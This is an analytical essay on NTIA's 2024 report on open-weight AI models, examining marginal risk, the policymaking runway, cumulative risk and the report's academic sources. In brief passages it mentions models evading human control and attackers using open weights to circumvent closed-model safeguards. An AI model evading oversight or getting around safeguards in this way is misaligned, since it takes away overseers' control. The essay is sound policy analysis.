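If nobody knows how dangerous a release is, the side with the burden of proof loses. In the letter published by Stanford HAI, the researchers put that burden on those who wanted restrictions. GitHub similarly told NTIA that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify restrictions, and BSA, a software industry association, wrote that the government should consider specific policies only as it better understood that risk. MIRI would put the burden on the developer, because it thinks no company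 should be free to impose extreme risks on people who have not agreed to them.

Restricting a model only on strong proof of danger can lead to the wrong decision, and so can allowing its release only when it is almost certainly safe. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 units and has a 2% chance of causing harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, twice the benefit, so it would be better not to publish. If the chance of harm were 0.5%, the expected harm would be 5 and publication would be worthwhile. The first rule would allow publication in both cases, and the second would block it in both.

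Measuring marginal risk does not determine who bears the burden of proof, since an official could measure it and still decide to be cautious. People who think restrictions should require strong evidence therefore need other arguments. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) argued from past disputes over encryption that restrictions would not work and would slow innovation and reduce competition, so caution also has drawbacks. Several commenters told NTIA that publishing weights is speech protected by the US Constitution, though NTIA also cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that there is no general constitutional right to distribute them.

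MIRI's own standard would also be very hard to meet. MIRI accepts that a model may count as safe if a skilled evaluator, using every available technique, cannot get meaningful help from it with a dangerous task. But it also says that nobody can yet be sure a model lacks a particular ability, or that others will not add it later. Applied strictly, the standard would mean that no developer could ever publish a powerful model. A more workable rule would require less proof of danger where the possible harm is greater. Officials would then need much better evidence to restrict a model that might increase spam than one that might help start a pandemic. This rule is compatible with measuring marginal risk, but it conflicts with the letter's demand for substantial evidence before most new requirements.

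### Evidence that arrives after release

The clearest evidence that a model helps criminals is that they have used it, but by then the developer of an open-weight model can no longer withdraw it. Tests before release help only in part, because a published model may become more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. According to MIRI, people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, such as better instructions, additional training, or software that lets a model carry out long tasks.

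The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised this concern while accepting that marginal risk was important to consider. It acknowledged that the RAND and OpenAI studies had found no significant advantage from using language models over the internet alone, but thought this might offer "cold comfort". In OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on all five measures, though none of the differences was statistically significant. No study had properly measured how much a model trained on virology papers, or a chatbot combined with a biological design tool, might help someone. Practical obstacles were also shrinking, since customers could rent time on automated laboratory equipment and operate it remotely.

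Small studies can miss a real effect. Suppose 10% of people can complete a dangerous task with web search alone, and 20% can with both web search and a model. If a researcher puts 20 people in each group, the expected result is two successes without the model and four with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The researcher would report no statistically significant difference, even though the model had doubled the success rate.

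The best reply is that researchers can study the risk before a crime occurs. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can remove its safeguards, train it on the most worrying material and compare people who use it with people who have only the internet. Closed models also give some warning, because open ones tend to reach similar abilities later. The Center for AI Policy put the delay at about a year and a half in its comment to NTIA, and NTIA treated leading closed models as a possible source of early warning. Kapoor and Bommasani's final step, in which analysts state their assumptions about future models, also allows for forecasts.

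This answers much of the objection, provided that someone does the testing before release. If testing is left to developers, those most eager to publish may do the least. The Future of Life Institute's proposal for compulsory testing would address that problem but not techniques people invent after release, so officials would still have to allow some margin for error.

### Small steps that add up

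When analysts compare each new open-weight model with those already available, every release raises the baseline for the next. Small increases in risk can then add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

Suppose 100 frauds of a certain kind succeed each year. Developers then release ten models, one after another, and each raises the annual number of successful frauds by 10%. After *n* releases, the number is 100 × 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>.

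| Release (invented figures) | Successful frauds a year | Rise over the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

An official who blocked only releases that individually raised fraud by more than 25% would approve all ten, and fraud would rise to about 2.6 times its original level. If the official instead measured the total increase from the original level, the third release would exceed the limit.

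The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write for governments, described broad agreement that the risks of openness should be judged by the standard of marginal risk. The 2026 edition warned that small increases in risk can accumulate from one release to the next. This warning is compatible with the earlier agreement, but it means that a low result for each model is not enough to show that the overall risk is low.

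Kapoor and Bommasani's framework, however, allows any baseline, including a fixed one. Using the fraud rate of a particular year, for example, would show the accumulation. The objection therefore applies only to the moving baseline, though that baseline suits a decision about a single release, and NTIA also chose it for decisions about restricting weights.

A fixed baseline can also mislead, because it counts harm from earlier models against the latest developer. In the example, blocking the tenth release would prevent only about 24 of the 159 frauds a year, since the nine models before it account for the rest. The moving baseline measures what blocking one model would achieve, while the fixed one measures the effect of a policy of approving models like it. A government could use both by setting a limit on the total increase it would accept and measuring how much of that limit each release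 used up.

The increases from successive releases may also not accumulate. If banks responded to each release by stopping a tenth of the frauds that would otherwise succeed, each round would multiply the total by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and after ten rounds there would be about 90 frauds a year, fewer than at the start. The framework's step on defences is meant to account for this. Whether defenders can keep up depends on the kind of harm. Banks can update their checks within weeks, but a country cannot develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

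Withers noted that the effect of publishing a particular model fades as developers release the weights of more capable ones, but that policy influences how quickly that happens. Delaying one model may achieve little if a similar one appears the next month, but the government may gain time to prepare if it delays all models above a certain level of capability.

### One dangerous model as an excuse for another

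If a closed model already helps people do something dangerous, an open-weight model that gives the same help adds little marginal risk. Weak safeguards on closed models therefore make an open release look safer, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 would-be fraudsters. A company could also excuse a poorly safeguarded closed model by pointing to the open weights already available, and the next open developer could excuse its own release by pointing to that closed model.

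Seger and colleagues found that attackers can use an open model's weights to find ways around the safeguards on closed models, so an earlier open release may be part of the reason the closed-model baseline is so weak. An analyst who then compared a new open model with that baseline would be treating the damage from one release as evidence that another was harmless.

An open model and a closed model that are equally dangerous on the day of release may not stay equally dangerous, because the developer can later repair or withdraw only the closed one. Seger and colleagues were most concerned about this difference, which an analyst who looks only at the day of release will miss.

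Supporters of marginal risk can reply that it measures what a restriction would achieve, not whether a model is safe. If an open model and a closed one do the same harm, restricting only the open one will not help much, and the government should deal with both. NTIA said that distributing an unsafe open model is not made wise by the existence of equally unsafe systems. Under the approach in the September 2024 joint statement, which also covers closed models, a dangerous closed model can no longer be used to justify releasing a dangerous open one, because both would count as adding risk.

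The reply is logically sound, but it relies on someone acting against the closed model. If officials use the comparison to leave the open model alone and do nothing about the closed one, both stay in use. A government that relied on marginal risk to justify open release would therefore also need a policy for closed models.

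## What the 2024 report recommended and how it reasoned

NTIA's officials accepted marginal risk as the right measure of danger, but they also shared its critics' main worry that the evidence may appear only after someone has published the weights. They therefore advised the government to leave publication unrestricted for now, watch closed models for signs of what open ones will soon be able to do, and prepare to intervene.

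### Three conditions for counting a risk

NTIA limited its analysis to harms and benefits that policy could plausibly affect. Each had to meet all of these conditions before the agency called it marginal:

1. It differs in size between dual-use foundation models with public weights and those without. All such models sometimes state falsehoods, for example, so an open model's ordinary errors do not count.
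2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology or for AI models outside the President's definition. This excludes information that anyone can find with a search engine, and harm that people can do just as well with a smaller model.
3. It comes from models that developers have yet to publish, over and above those already public. If people can already download a model that writes convincing scam emails, a new one that writes them no better adds nothing.

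The third condition matters most for restrictions, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. It matters less for measures such as better email filters, which also protect people from models that are already available.

Together, NTIA's conditions are demanding because they require a new model to add risk beyond every baseline. In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be fraudsters, the marginal risk was 60, 30 or 10 extra successes, depending on the baseline. An official deciding whether to block the model could therefore count at most 10.

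The conditions also apply to benefits, which Kapoor and Bommasani's framework does not weigh. A hospital that already runs an open model on its own patient records benefits from a new one only to the extent that it is better. This weakens the case for a release as well as the case against it.

NTIA wanted the comparison so that the government would not impose stricter rules on open models than on alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It still held that an unsafe open release is not excused because other systems are equally unsafe, and it wanted the risks of both open models and the alternatives managed. A risk that fails the first condition can therefore be serious, but it is a poor reason to single out open models.

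The third condition focuses on future releases, but most research examines models that people can already use. This research provides a baseline but cannot measure what an unreleased model would add. NTIA acknowledged that its report gave "relatively little insight" into future releases, and that evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release.

### What the agency found

NTIA thought public weights might increase the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by making models easier to obtain, alter and pass on. It singled out biological design tools, which may produce new information, whereas chatbots mostly spread what is already available. Like Bommasani and colleagues, it pointed out that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part of making one.

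The agency then made its most quoted claim about risk, that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with information on the internet. Uplift means an improvement in a person's ability to do something harmful. The evidence given for the claim is weaker than the claim itself. Its only endnote cites a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. On the same page, NTIA says, citing the RAND study, that it is unclear how the weapons information from open models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines. The claim also covered only the models of July 2024. The agency expected that later models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected weapons data, or if the models became much better at multi-step reasoning.

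NTIA was less definite about cyberattacks, concluding that the marginal risk was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It thought the largest added risk in the near term might come from phishing and other ways of tricking people, and noted a report that criminals had used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. But attackers could already download free hacking tools such as Metasploit, and might not bother to rebuild their methods around a language model. Open weights also help defenders, since a company can use an open model to search its own systems for flaws without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

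The report's firmest finding concerned sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. NTIA wrote that open models represent "an increase in marginal risk" over both closed models and existing technology because they allow people to produce such images quickly and in large numbers. The agency gave much the same reasons as Kapoor and Bommasani, but added that closed models do not prevent all such abuse. For example, the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 were made with a closed model.

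The agency was inconsistent about political deepfakes. It wrote that open models had introduced marginal risk to democratic processes, but also that current open models might not make the problem substantially worse, because people could already produce deepfakes with closed models. A proprietary voice-cloning model produced the fake President Biden voice in the January 2024 robocalls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire.

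NTIA saw both risks and benefits for US foreign policy in open models. It noted that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Rival states could adapt the American models for military use and, as Withers had warned, get round US chip controls. But publishing models could also persuade other countries to build on American models instead of a rival's, and strengthen ties with partners that favour openness, among them France, Poland and South Korea. OpenAI had told the agency that it could disrupt hackers working for foreign states because they were using its closed models. The agency also inferred from this that such hackers may choose closed models even when open ones are available. It said the marginal effect of open models on rival states' military research was unknown.

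The agency expected publishing weights to have only modest effects on competition among the companies that train the largest models. Meta was on course to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed national research resource for academics and others would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Publishing weights does not close that gap, and it may make the market look more competitive than it is. The agency saw clearer gains among businesses that build products on existing models.

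The President's definition also included models that evade human control, the danger that most concerned MIRI. In an endnote, NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative" and said AI agents were at too early a stage for an in-depth discussion of it.

The agency declined to say whether the marginal risks exceeded the marginal benefits, either overall or in any one field, because it thought models were changing too quickly. Even on sexual images, where it found that open weights had made the harm worse, it did not judge whether open weights did more harm than good.

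### Models too small for the definition

Another problem with the finding on sexual images was that it concerned models the President had not asked about. NTIA knew of no open image generator above the threshold of 10 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people could use to make child sexual abuse material, had 860 million, less than a tenth of that. The agency acknowledged that it had extrapolated from models outside the definition when discussing harm to society.

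Applied strictly, the second condition would exclude these images from the marginal risks because smaller models already produce them, and the third would exclude them because those models' weights are already public. By including them, NTIA gave the President a fuller account of the harm but departed from its own test. A restriction on dual-use foundation models would also not affect the smaller models behind the harm NTIA was surest about, and NTIA listed this among the drawbacks of restrictions.

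Parameter count was also becoming a worse guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell outside the definition, but it outperformed Llama 2 70B, which had 70 billion and met the size requirement, on a number of standard tests. Some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA therefore suggested that officials look at ten factors, including the computing power and data used in training, the kinds of information a model can process, how many people use it and its test performance.

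The report did not propose a new threshold, and an endnote explains why choosing one is difficult. If small models become more capable, that would be a reason to broaden the definition. But if powerful models become cheap enough for many people to train, the government may be unable to enforce a rule that covers them all, which would be a reason to narrow it.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA considered three policies. The first was for the government to restrict the weights of certain classes of model. It could ban their publication, control their export, require licences or make developers widen access in stages. This might keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and rival states, but the agency argued that restrictions would also make advanced models harder to examine, slow research (including research on safety) and push investment and talent abroad. It added that the risk would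 remain if other countries kept publishing similar weights. NTIA also noted the constitutional objection to restrictions, and acknowledged that narrow ones might do less harm than broad ones.

The second policy was to monitor models continuously and build the ability to respond. This would give the government time to hire experts and let it act against specific risks, while the public kept the benefits of open weights. But it would cost a good deal of public money, and companies would have to supply information, which could burden small firms and expose trade secrets. NTIA acknowledged that poorly done monitoring could use up money without substantially reducing the risks.

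The third policy was to accept openness, or to promote it through subsidies and government purchasing. Doing little would put the least regulatory burden on developers, and active support might help universities regain some of the ground they had lost to companies in AI research. But the agency thought this policy would limit the government's ability to understand or prepare for new risks, and that incentives for openness might well make many of those risks worse.

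The 2024 report recommended monitoring open-weight models, along with some promotion of them. It did not find enough evidence to conclude that restrictions were "currently appropriate, nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future".

NTIA gave reasons for waiting to restrict open weights, although a cautious official with the same evidence might restrict first and relax the rules later. It argued that a ban would prevent researchers, regulators and companies from learning about the technology just when they needed evidence. A ban would also impose substantial burdens, and so "should require significant evidence of risk". The agency presented its advice as a continuation of the long-standing US policy of favouring wide access to digital technology.

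NTIA wanted officials to consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA report reveals support for open AI models* called this a relatively high standard. It is also vague, because NTIA gave no way to tell whether a release whose expected harm was twice its benefit, as in an earlier example, would meet it.

Much of the public heard a simpler message than the report's, and NTIA helped to spread it. Its press release, headed "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", described the recommendations as "embracing openness". Nextgov's headline, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), gave the same impression. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, mentioned the monitoring but reported only half of the conclusion, that there was insufficient evidence to justify restrictions.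 A fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued the same day was closer to the report, and its heading put monitoring first. FedScoop, which covers government technology, likewise emphasised that the advice against restrictions applied "at this time".

NTIA opposed restricting any model weights for the time being and suggested that the government might subsidise open models. But it considered a policy of simply accepting or promoting openness and did not adopt it. It asked for audits, compulsory where appropriate, and for criteria to decide which models should be tested before their weights are published. It also wanted the government to remain able to stop a release.

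### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

The plan had three steps. First, officials would collect evidence through audits, government research and grants to outside researchers. For each risk, including unlikely ones, they would keep a file with one or more indicators, a threshold for each and possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as a model's ability to carry out tasks in the outside world, or social, such as how many people use a certain system or how easily people can buy a dangerous material.

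Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. If a model or a group of models crossed one, they would consider acting. They might allow the public to use a model only through a hosted service, or prevent all access to it. They might also leave the model unrestricted and take other measures, such as controlling physical materials or helping online platforms remove abusive images. NTIA expected that these other measures would often be the most effective. It mentioned export law and new legislation as possible grounds for restricting models, but did not examine in detail what the law allowed.

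The scheme depends on the early warning that leading closed models provide. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in those models and appearing in open-weight ones. Officials would use that time to test the closed model, decide whether the capability was too dangerous to publish and, if so, act before an open model had it. This is why a report about open weights recommended audits of closed models and looked to the government's new AI Safety Institute to test them.

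The agency did not estimate the length of the runway beyond "months or years", and commenters disagreed about it. The Center for AI Policy estimated a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI estimated that open models were six months to a year behind OpenAI's. Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, thought the delay was shrinking, because an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said no general estimate was possible.

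The differences matter because government takes time to act. Suppose testing a closed model takes three months, deciding what to do takes another three, and the legal steps take six. A restriction would then take effect six months before an open model caught up if the runway were 18 months, but four months too late if it were eight. The shorter the runway, the more of this work officials must do in advance, including the legal work that NTIA left aside. The method also gives no warning of a capability that appears first in an open model, so the agency wanted officials to track how quickly open models were closing the gap and whether one was about to overtake closed ones.

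NTIA wrote that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks from foundation models, and a significant part of its advice was to build that capacity. The agency had no power to provide the necessary staff or money itself. Without them, publication would remain unrestricted and no one would monitor the risks, which would in practice be the hands-off policy that NTIA had declined to recommend.

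### A worked example of a decision

In an appendix, NTIA showed how officials might handle the risk that AI models enable more people inside the country to make a weapon. The two indicators are how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how easily that person can get the materials. Evaluators would first red-team the leading open and closed models by trying to get dangerous help from them. Experts would then judge how much the model had added and what equipment the person would still need.

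The two answers lead to a cell in a grid, which lists the measures the responsible agency could consider:

- "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for particular classes of model.
- "Materials" means restricting access to particular materials.
- "Tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models through the developer's service with certain data, such as biological data.

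| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | models, materials or tuning | models, materials or tuning | models, materials or tuning | materials or tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | models, materials or tuning | models, materials or tuning | models or materials | materials |
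| Specialist supplier, light regulation | models, materials or tuning | models, materials or tuning | models or materials | nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | models | models | nothing | nothing |

In NTIA's example, someone with a specialised master's degree can make a weapon with the help of a language model and materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The grid gives the option of restricting either certain classes of model or the materials. If the government restricted the materials by regulating the supplier heavily, the case would move to the bottom row, where the same person's cell reads "nothing", and the models could stay public.

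If a better model lets a hobbyist do the same, the case moves one column to the left. Because the materials are already heavily regulated, the only measure left is to restrict models.

Restricting models is an option in 11 of the grid's 16 cells, which suggests that NTIA did not simply endorse openness. But restriction is the only option in just two cells, and it always covers closed models as well as open-weight ones. NTIA stressed that the grid illustrated a method and did not propose actual thresholds, and that agencies with expertise in a particular danger should set their own.

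The grid's columns also record who can make a weapon with a model but not who could make one without it, which the rest of the analysis treats as essential. If people with a master's degree could already make one from library books, the grid would still list a restriction on models as an option, though it would achieve little. The experts' judgement of how much the model adds is meant to prevent this, but the grid has no row or column for it. Officials who used the grid without that judgement would be measuring total risk instead of marginal risk.

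## How much of the report can be traced to the academic work

Endnote 30 is the main documentary evidence that the Princeton and Stanford researchers influenced the report. NTIA uses it to support the statement that commenters "generally agreed" that an analysis of marginal risks and benefits was appropriate. In the endnote, NTIA quotes 17 commenters, then cites an open letter from civil society groups and Kapoor and Bommasani's paper, which it describes as presenting a marginal-risk framework. NTIA therefore knew of the academic framework and named it as a source for its method. The endnote doesn't show whether the framework changed officials' views or gave them a reference for what they already believed.

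### The 17 commenters

All 17 quotations use the term "marginal risk", although NTIA's question about the risks of open models did not, so the commenters didn't take the term from that question. But the quotations can't show how common the term was by March 2024, because NTIA probably chose them for containing it. They come from about 5% of the 332 comments. In the endnote, NTIA presents them as examples and quotes nobody who objected to the approach.

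At least three of the 17 commenters cited the paper. One was the group of 21 researchers who sent a joint letter, most of whom had co-written the paper. Another was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which named Kapoor in the sentence that NTIA quoted. The third was the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a group of experts from several sectors and disciplines. Its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024) quoted the paper's definition of marginal risk in a footnote. The number may be higher, because NTIA cut citations or links from the passages it quoted from several other commenters, including Meta and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation.

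Public Knowledge, CDT, Meta and GitHub also compared open models with both closed models and existing technology, as the paper did. Meta came closest to the paper, putting "marginal risk analysis" in quotation marks and listing the same two baselines.

The other ten used the term with a looser comparison or none. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, put "the Question of Marginal Risk" in a section title and asked the government to replace vague discussion of risk with a precise account of what open models add. The software company Databricks wrote that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh the marginal risks" and wanted even the most advanced weights allowed, but it did not argue for measuring those risks.

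Eight of the 17 were companies or business associations: Microsoft, GitHub (which Microsoft owns), Meta, Databricks, Holistic AI, the Consumer Technology Association, BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce. Several had a commercial interest in open release, so a test that required evidence of added risk suited them. The academics may have influenced NTIA partly by giving these companies a respectable argument.

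The 17 were also less independent of one another than the list suggests. Meta, GitHub and Mozilla each had an employee among the paper's co-authors, so their recommendations to assess marginal risk partly repeated a position their own staff had helped to write.

### One passage under two names

The first quotation in endnote 30 is a paragraph that NTIA credits to page 2 of the working group's comment. It calls on the federal government to "prioritize understanding of marginal risk" and says that the risks of open models "do not exist in a vacuum". The same paragraph appears word for word as the second numbered point of the letter Stanford HAI published. NTIA quotes the letter's opening point next, under Bommasani's name.

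The passage is not on page 2 of the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's published comment. NTIA's staff had that comment, since they quote it accurately elsewhere in the report, with the right page numbers. Most likely, someone attached the group's name to the researchers' text through a clerical error. Endnote 30 therefore presents two quotations from one letter as the views of two commenters.

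The group still belongs on a list of commenters who discussed marginal risk, but its view was more cautious than the wording NTIA attributed to it. On page 2 it wrote that any analysis of marginal risk should cover the full range from fully open to fully closed release and include unforeseeable uses. It thought focusing on weights could be misleading because training data and how a company deploys a model may matter more. It recommended "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests proportionate to a release's risk, along with a general policy bias towards access. The researchers had not asked for such delays in their letter.

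The two comments were also linked through Alondra Nelson, who signed the letter and heads the laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that hosts the working group.

### The rest of the citation trail

NTIA cites Kapoor and Bommasani's paper in 15 of the report's 286 endnotes. It cites CDT's comment in 12, and Seger and colleagues' case for restricting highly capable models in four. Including the researchers' letter, the December 2023 Stanford brief and shorter pieces by Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan raises the count of 15 to 21.

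| What NTIA used the work for | Work cited | Endnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Defining and measuring marginal risk | Paper, letter | 30, 90 |
| Describing degrees of openness | Stanford brief | 23 |
| Doubting how much open models help hackers | Paper | 63, 64 |
| Drawing lessons from smaller image models | Paper, as quoted by another commenter | 92 |
| Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults | Paper | 100, 107 |
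| Doubting that cheaper text means more effective disinformation | Paper, 2023 article | 123, 124 |
| Effects on competition | Paper, letter | 163, 181, 185 |
| Effects on research | Paper, letter, 2023 essay | 189, 192, 198, 202, 203, 233 |
| Acting downstream of the model | 2024 essay | 266, 285 |

A few other endnotes cite separate work by some of the same people, such as a 2021 paper led by Bommasani on foundation models in general.

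Not all of these citations support openness. NTIA also cited the academic work for its points about the lack of user feedback and concentration in the market for computing power.

NTIA cited only Kapoor and Bommasani for its firmest finding about risk, which was on sexual images. The finding covers both adults and children, but NTIA acknowledged in the endnote that the paper's discussion concerned images of non-consenting adults in particular. NTIA had other evidence of the harm itself, including reports from the Internet Watch Foundation and Stanford's Internet Observatory. It relied on the paper for the claim that open models made the harm worse than closed models and older technology did.

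The other important use of the academic work was in NTIA's advice that officials consider acting downstream of the model. The only source for that advice was *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor dated 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed.

An endnote shows that an official used a source to support a sentence, but not that the idea came from that source, because people also look for references after deciding what to write. The endnote on sexual images is fairly good evidence of influence, since the sentence depends on a comparison found in the cited paper and few others. The citations on research and competition are much weaker evidence, because many commenters told NTIA that open weights help universities and small firms, and NTIA often cites several of them for the same point.

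NTIA also cites the authors less often where it turns from describing risks to recommending policy. Only three of the policy chapter's 60 endnotes cite their work, and two of those cite the essay on acting downstream. NTIA cited research on decision-making in fields such as environmental policy when it introduced the idea of planning under uncertainty, with possible actions worked out in advance and set times for reviewing them. One of those works, from 2013, describes a method for making robust decisions in, to quote its title, "a deeply uncertain world". NTIA's scheme of indicators, thresholds and prepared responses resembles that research more than it resembles the marginal-risk paper.

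### What NTIA had asked before the comments arrived

NTIA's February 2024 consultation document, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, already cited the Stanford brief twice, once to support the statement that open models allow more oversight by outside experts and once to support the statement that openness is a matter of degree. Neither citation concerned marginal risk.

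Yet in the document, NTIA asked commenters to make the comparison that marginal risk requires. It asked how the risks of publishing weights compare with those of keeping them private. On security, it asked how the dangers compare with those of closed models and with those of "other types of software systems and information resources". These are the two baselines in Kapoor and Bommasani's definition, so NTIA had both before the paper was finished and before anyone had filed a comment.

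The brief had made the same comparison in December, and NTIA's staff had evidently read it, so they may have turned its argument into questions. Or they may have thought of the comparison themselves, since the President had asked about models with public weights in particular, and finding out what is special about such models requires comparing them with something. NTIA credited the brief for two minor points but not for this one, which slightly favours the second explanation. This is weak evidence, though, because questions in a consultation document often carry no citation.

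NTIA also asked in February whether commenters could estimate how long after a closed model is deployed an open one with similar performance appears. In the report, five months later, this interval became the "policymaking runway", and the plan for early warning depends on it. The marginal-risk framework has no equivalent. This part of the advice seems to have come from NTIA's own staff, or from someone who spoke to them before the consultation opened.

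### What the researchers asked for and what they got

A more demanding check on influence is to compare the letter's requests with the final advice.

| Request in the letter | What NTIA did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Put marginal risk at the front of the report | Made it the basis of the analysis | Adopted |
| Direct agencies to assess marginal risk | Advised officials to assess it for particular sectors or uses, with indicators and thresholds | Changed |
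| Fund research on the risks of open and closed models | Recommended grants, computing resources and the government's own research | Adopted |
| Consider measures downstream of the model | Expected these to be the most effective in many cases | Adopted |
| Consider requiring disclosure to the government and the public | Recommended disclosure and audits, compulsory if appropriate | Changed: stronger |
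| Build marginal-risk assessment into government purchasing | Discussed purchasing only as a way to promote openness | Absent |
| Avoid heavier burdens on developers of open models | Warned against unduly strict restrictions, but did not take up the letter's warning about liability | Changed: weaker |
| Base substantive requirements on substantial evidence | Wanted significant evidence before restrictions, but not before audits or pre-release tests | Changed: narrower |

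Most of what the researchers wanted is in the report in some form, but agreement can have causes other than their influence. Researchers nearly always ask for research funding, and a government that says it lacks evidence is likely to agree. On audits, NTIA cited its own March 2024 report on AI accountability, which had already called for independent audits, and for compulsory ones where a system posed a high risk to rights or safety. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group had also asked for mandatory disclosure by developers, in firmer terms than the letter.

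Requests that few other people made are more informative, because NTIA had fewer places to get them from. The clearest example is the proposal to build marginal-risk assessment into government purchasing. NTIA's staff certainly read it, since it is in the paragraph they quoted under the wrong name, but they left it out of their recommendations. NTIA did adopt the proposal to act downstream and cited nobody for it except two of the letter's signatories, so this is the recommendation most likely to have come from the academic work.

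As the last row of the table shows, NTIA departed from the letter by being willing to compel audits, and to require tests before some releases, to obtain the evidence. A developer could therefore face obligations while the case against its model was still unproven. This is closer to the working group's "precautionary friction" than to the letter.

The working group's comment also resembles NTIA's monitoring plan more closely than the letter does. The group told the government to separate four things when setting a threshold: the property it cares about, such as computing power; how it measures that property, such as the number of operations in training; the value that counts as too high; and the action that follows. NTIA's risk files have much the same parts, with indicators, thresholds and possible responses. The group also argued, as NTIA later did, that computing power alone was a poor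 guide to danger and that officials should look at several factors. NTIA does not cite the group for any of this. The group cited a 2023 piece by Bommasani on tiers for foundation models when it set out its four parts, so some of his thinking may have reached the plan through the group's comment. A search for his name in the endnotes would miss any such influence.

### From six steps to three conditions

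NTIA set out its three conditions and then discussed broad fields such as public safety and competition. It did not assess each misuse vector in six steps, as the full academic method would require.

NTIA kept the comparison with closed models and with existing technology. Its three conditions do not require an official to name the attacker and the method, list existing defences such as spam filters, estimate how well people could defend themselves against the new risk, or state the assumptions behind the answer. Some of this material appears in the appendix's worked example and in a separate discussion of uncertainty.

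Leaving out defences can change the result. In the earlier fraud example, the banks' new check cut the marginal risk from 10 to 5. An analyst following Kapoor and Bommasani would have to report 5, but reporting 10 would satisfy NTIA's conditions.

NTIA also used broader categories than the framework allows. It discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but recommended that future work treat them separately.

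NTIA also added benefits to the framework, a requirement that decisions about restrictions use already public weights as a baseline, and a comparison with smaller AI models outside the President's definition. CDT had proposed that comparison in its comment, pointing out that smaller models may carry similar risks and that their spread would be much harder to control. CDT is therefore a more likely source for it than the academics are.

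NTIA used the paper's definition of marginal risk carelessly in one place. It quotes the definition, which covers only "intentional misuse", at the start of its discussion of harm to society, but the same discussion includes accidental false statements by models and unintended discrimination. One might expect this mismatch if staff were using the concept loosely to organise material they had gathered for other reasons.

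The comparison suggests that the academics supplied the report's central concept and a few of its arguments, but not its method. NTIA is stricter than the academics about what counts as an added risk, but less strict about how to investigate one.

### Meetings, former officials and public statements

NTIA took written comments and says it also held extensive discussions with interested parties, including two public events with experts in policy and technology. It says its findings rest "in large part" on the feedback it received. This is the agency's most direct statement about outside influence, but it covers everyone who took part, including Meta and MIRI.

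The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wrote that it joined other non-profits in a listening session with NTIA's staff in February 2024, before the consultation opened, and called the session a precursor to the request for comment. OSI's head, Stefano Maffulli, had co-written the marginal-risk paper and later signed the letter. OSI, CDT and the Mozilla Foundation also signed the open letter that NTIA cites in endnote 30. NTIA's staff could have heard the researchers' argument at the session, but the fact that it took place does not show that anyone made the argument there.

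Several of the letter's signatories had worked in or advised the federal government. Nelson had been acting head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2022. Rohini Kosoglu had been domestic policy adviser to Vice President Kamala Harris, and Daniel Ho sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President. Although the signatories wrote in a personal capacity, Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) presented the letter as the work of scholars from three Stanford centres and other institutions. Officials may have paid more attention to the letter because of the signatories' government experience, but that does not show that any particular argument in it persuaded them.

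Alan Davidson's remark that NTIA had "already learned" to focus on marginal risks and benefits is the closest thing to an official's testimony about where that focus came from. He made it about a month after the request for comment, when most of the consultation's final-day submissions, including the researchers' letter, had probably not arrived. NTIA may have learned the approach from other officials. If it learned from outsiders, it probably did so through the December brief, the February paper or conversations, and the letter only confirmed it.

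Two members of his staff, Travis Hall and Bertram Lee, were better placed to know. The request for comment listed Hall as the contact for questions about it and Lee as the contact for people who submitted comments by post, which shows only that they worked on the consultation. If either of them described what the draft said before and after the comments came in, that would be stronger evidence than all 21 endnotes.

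## Whether the government would have reached the same answer anyway

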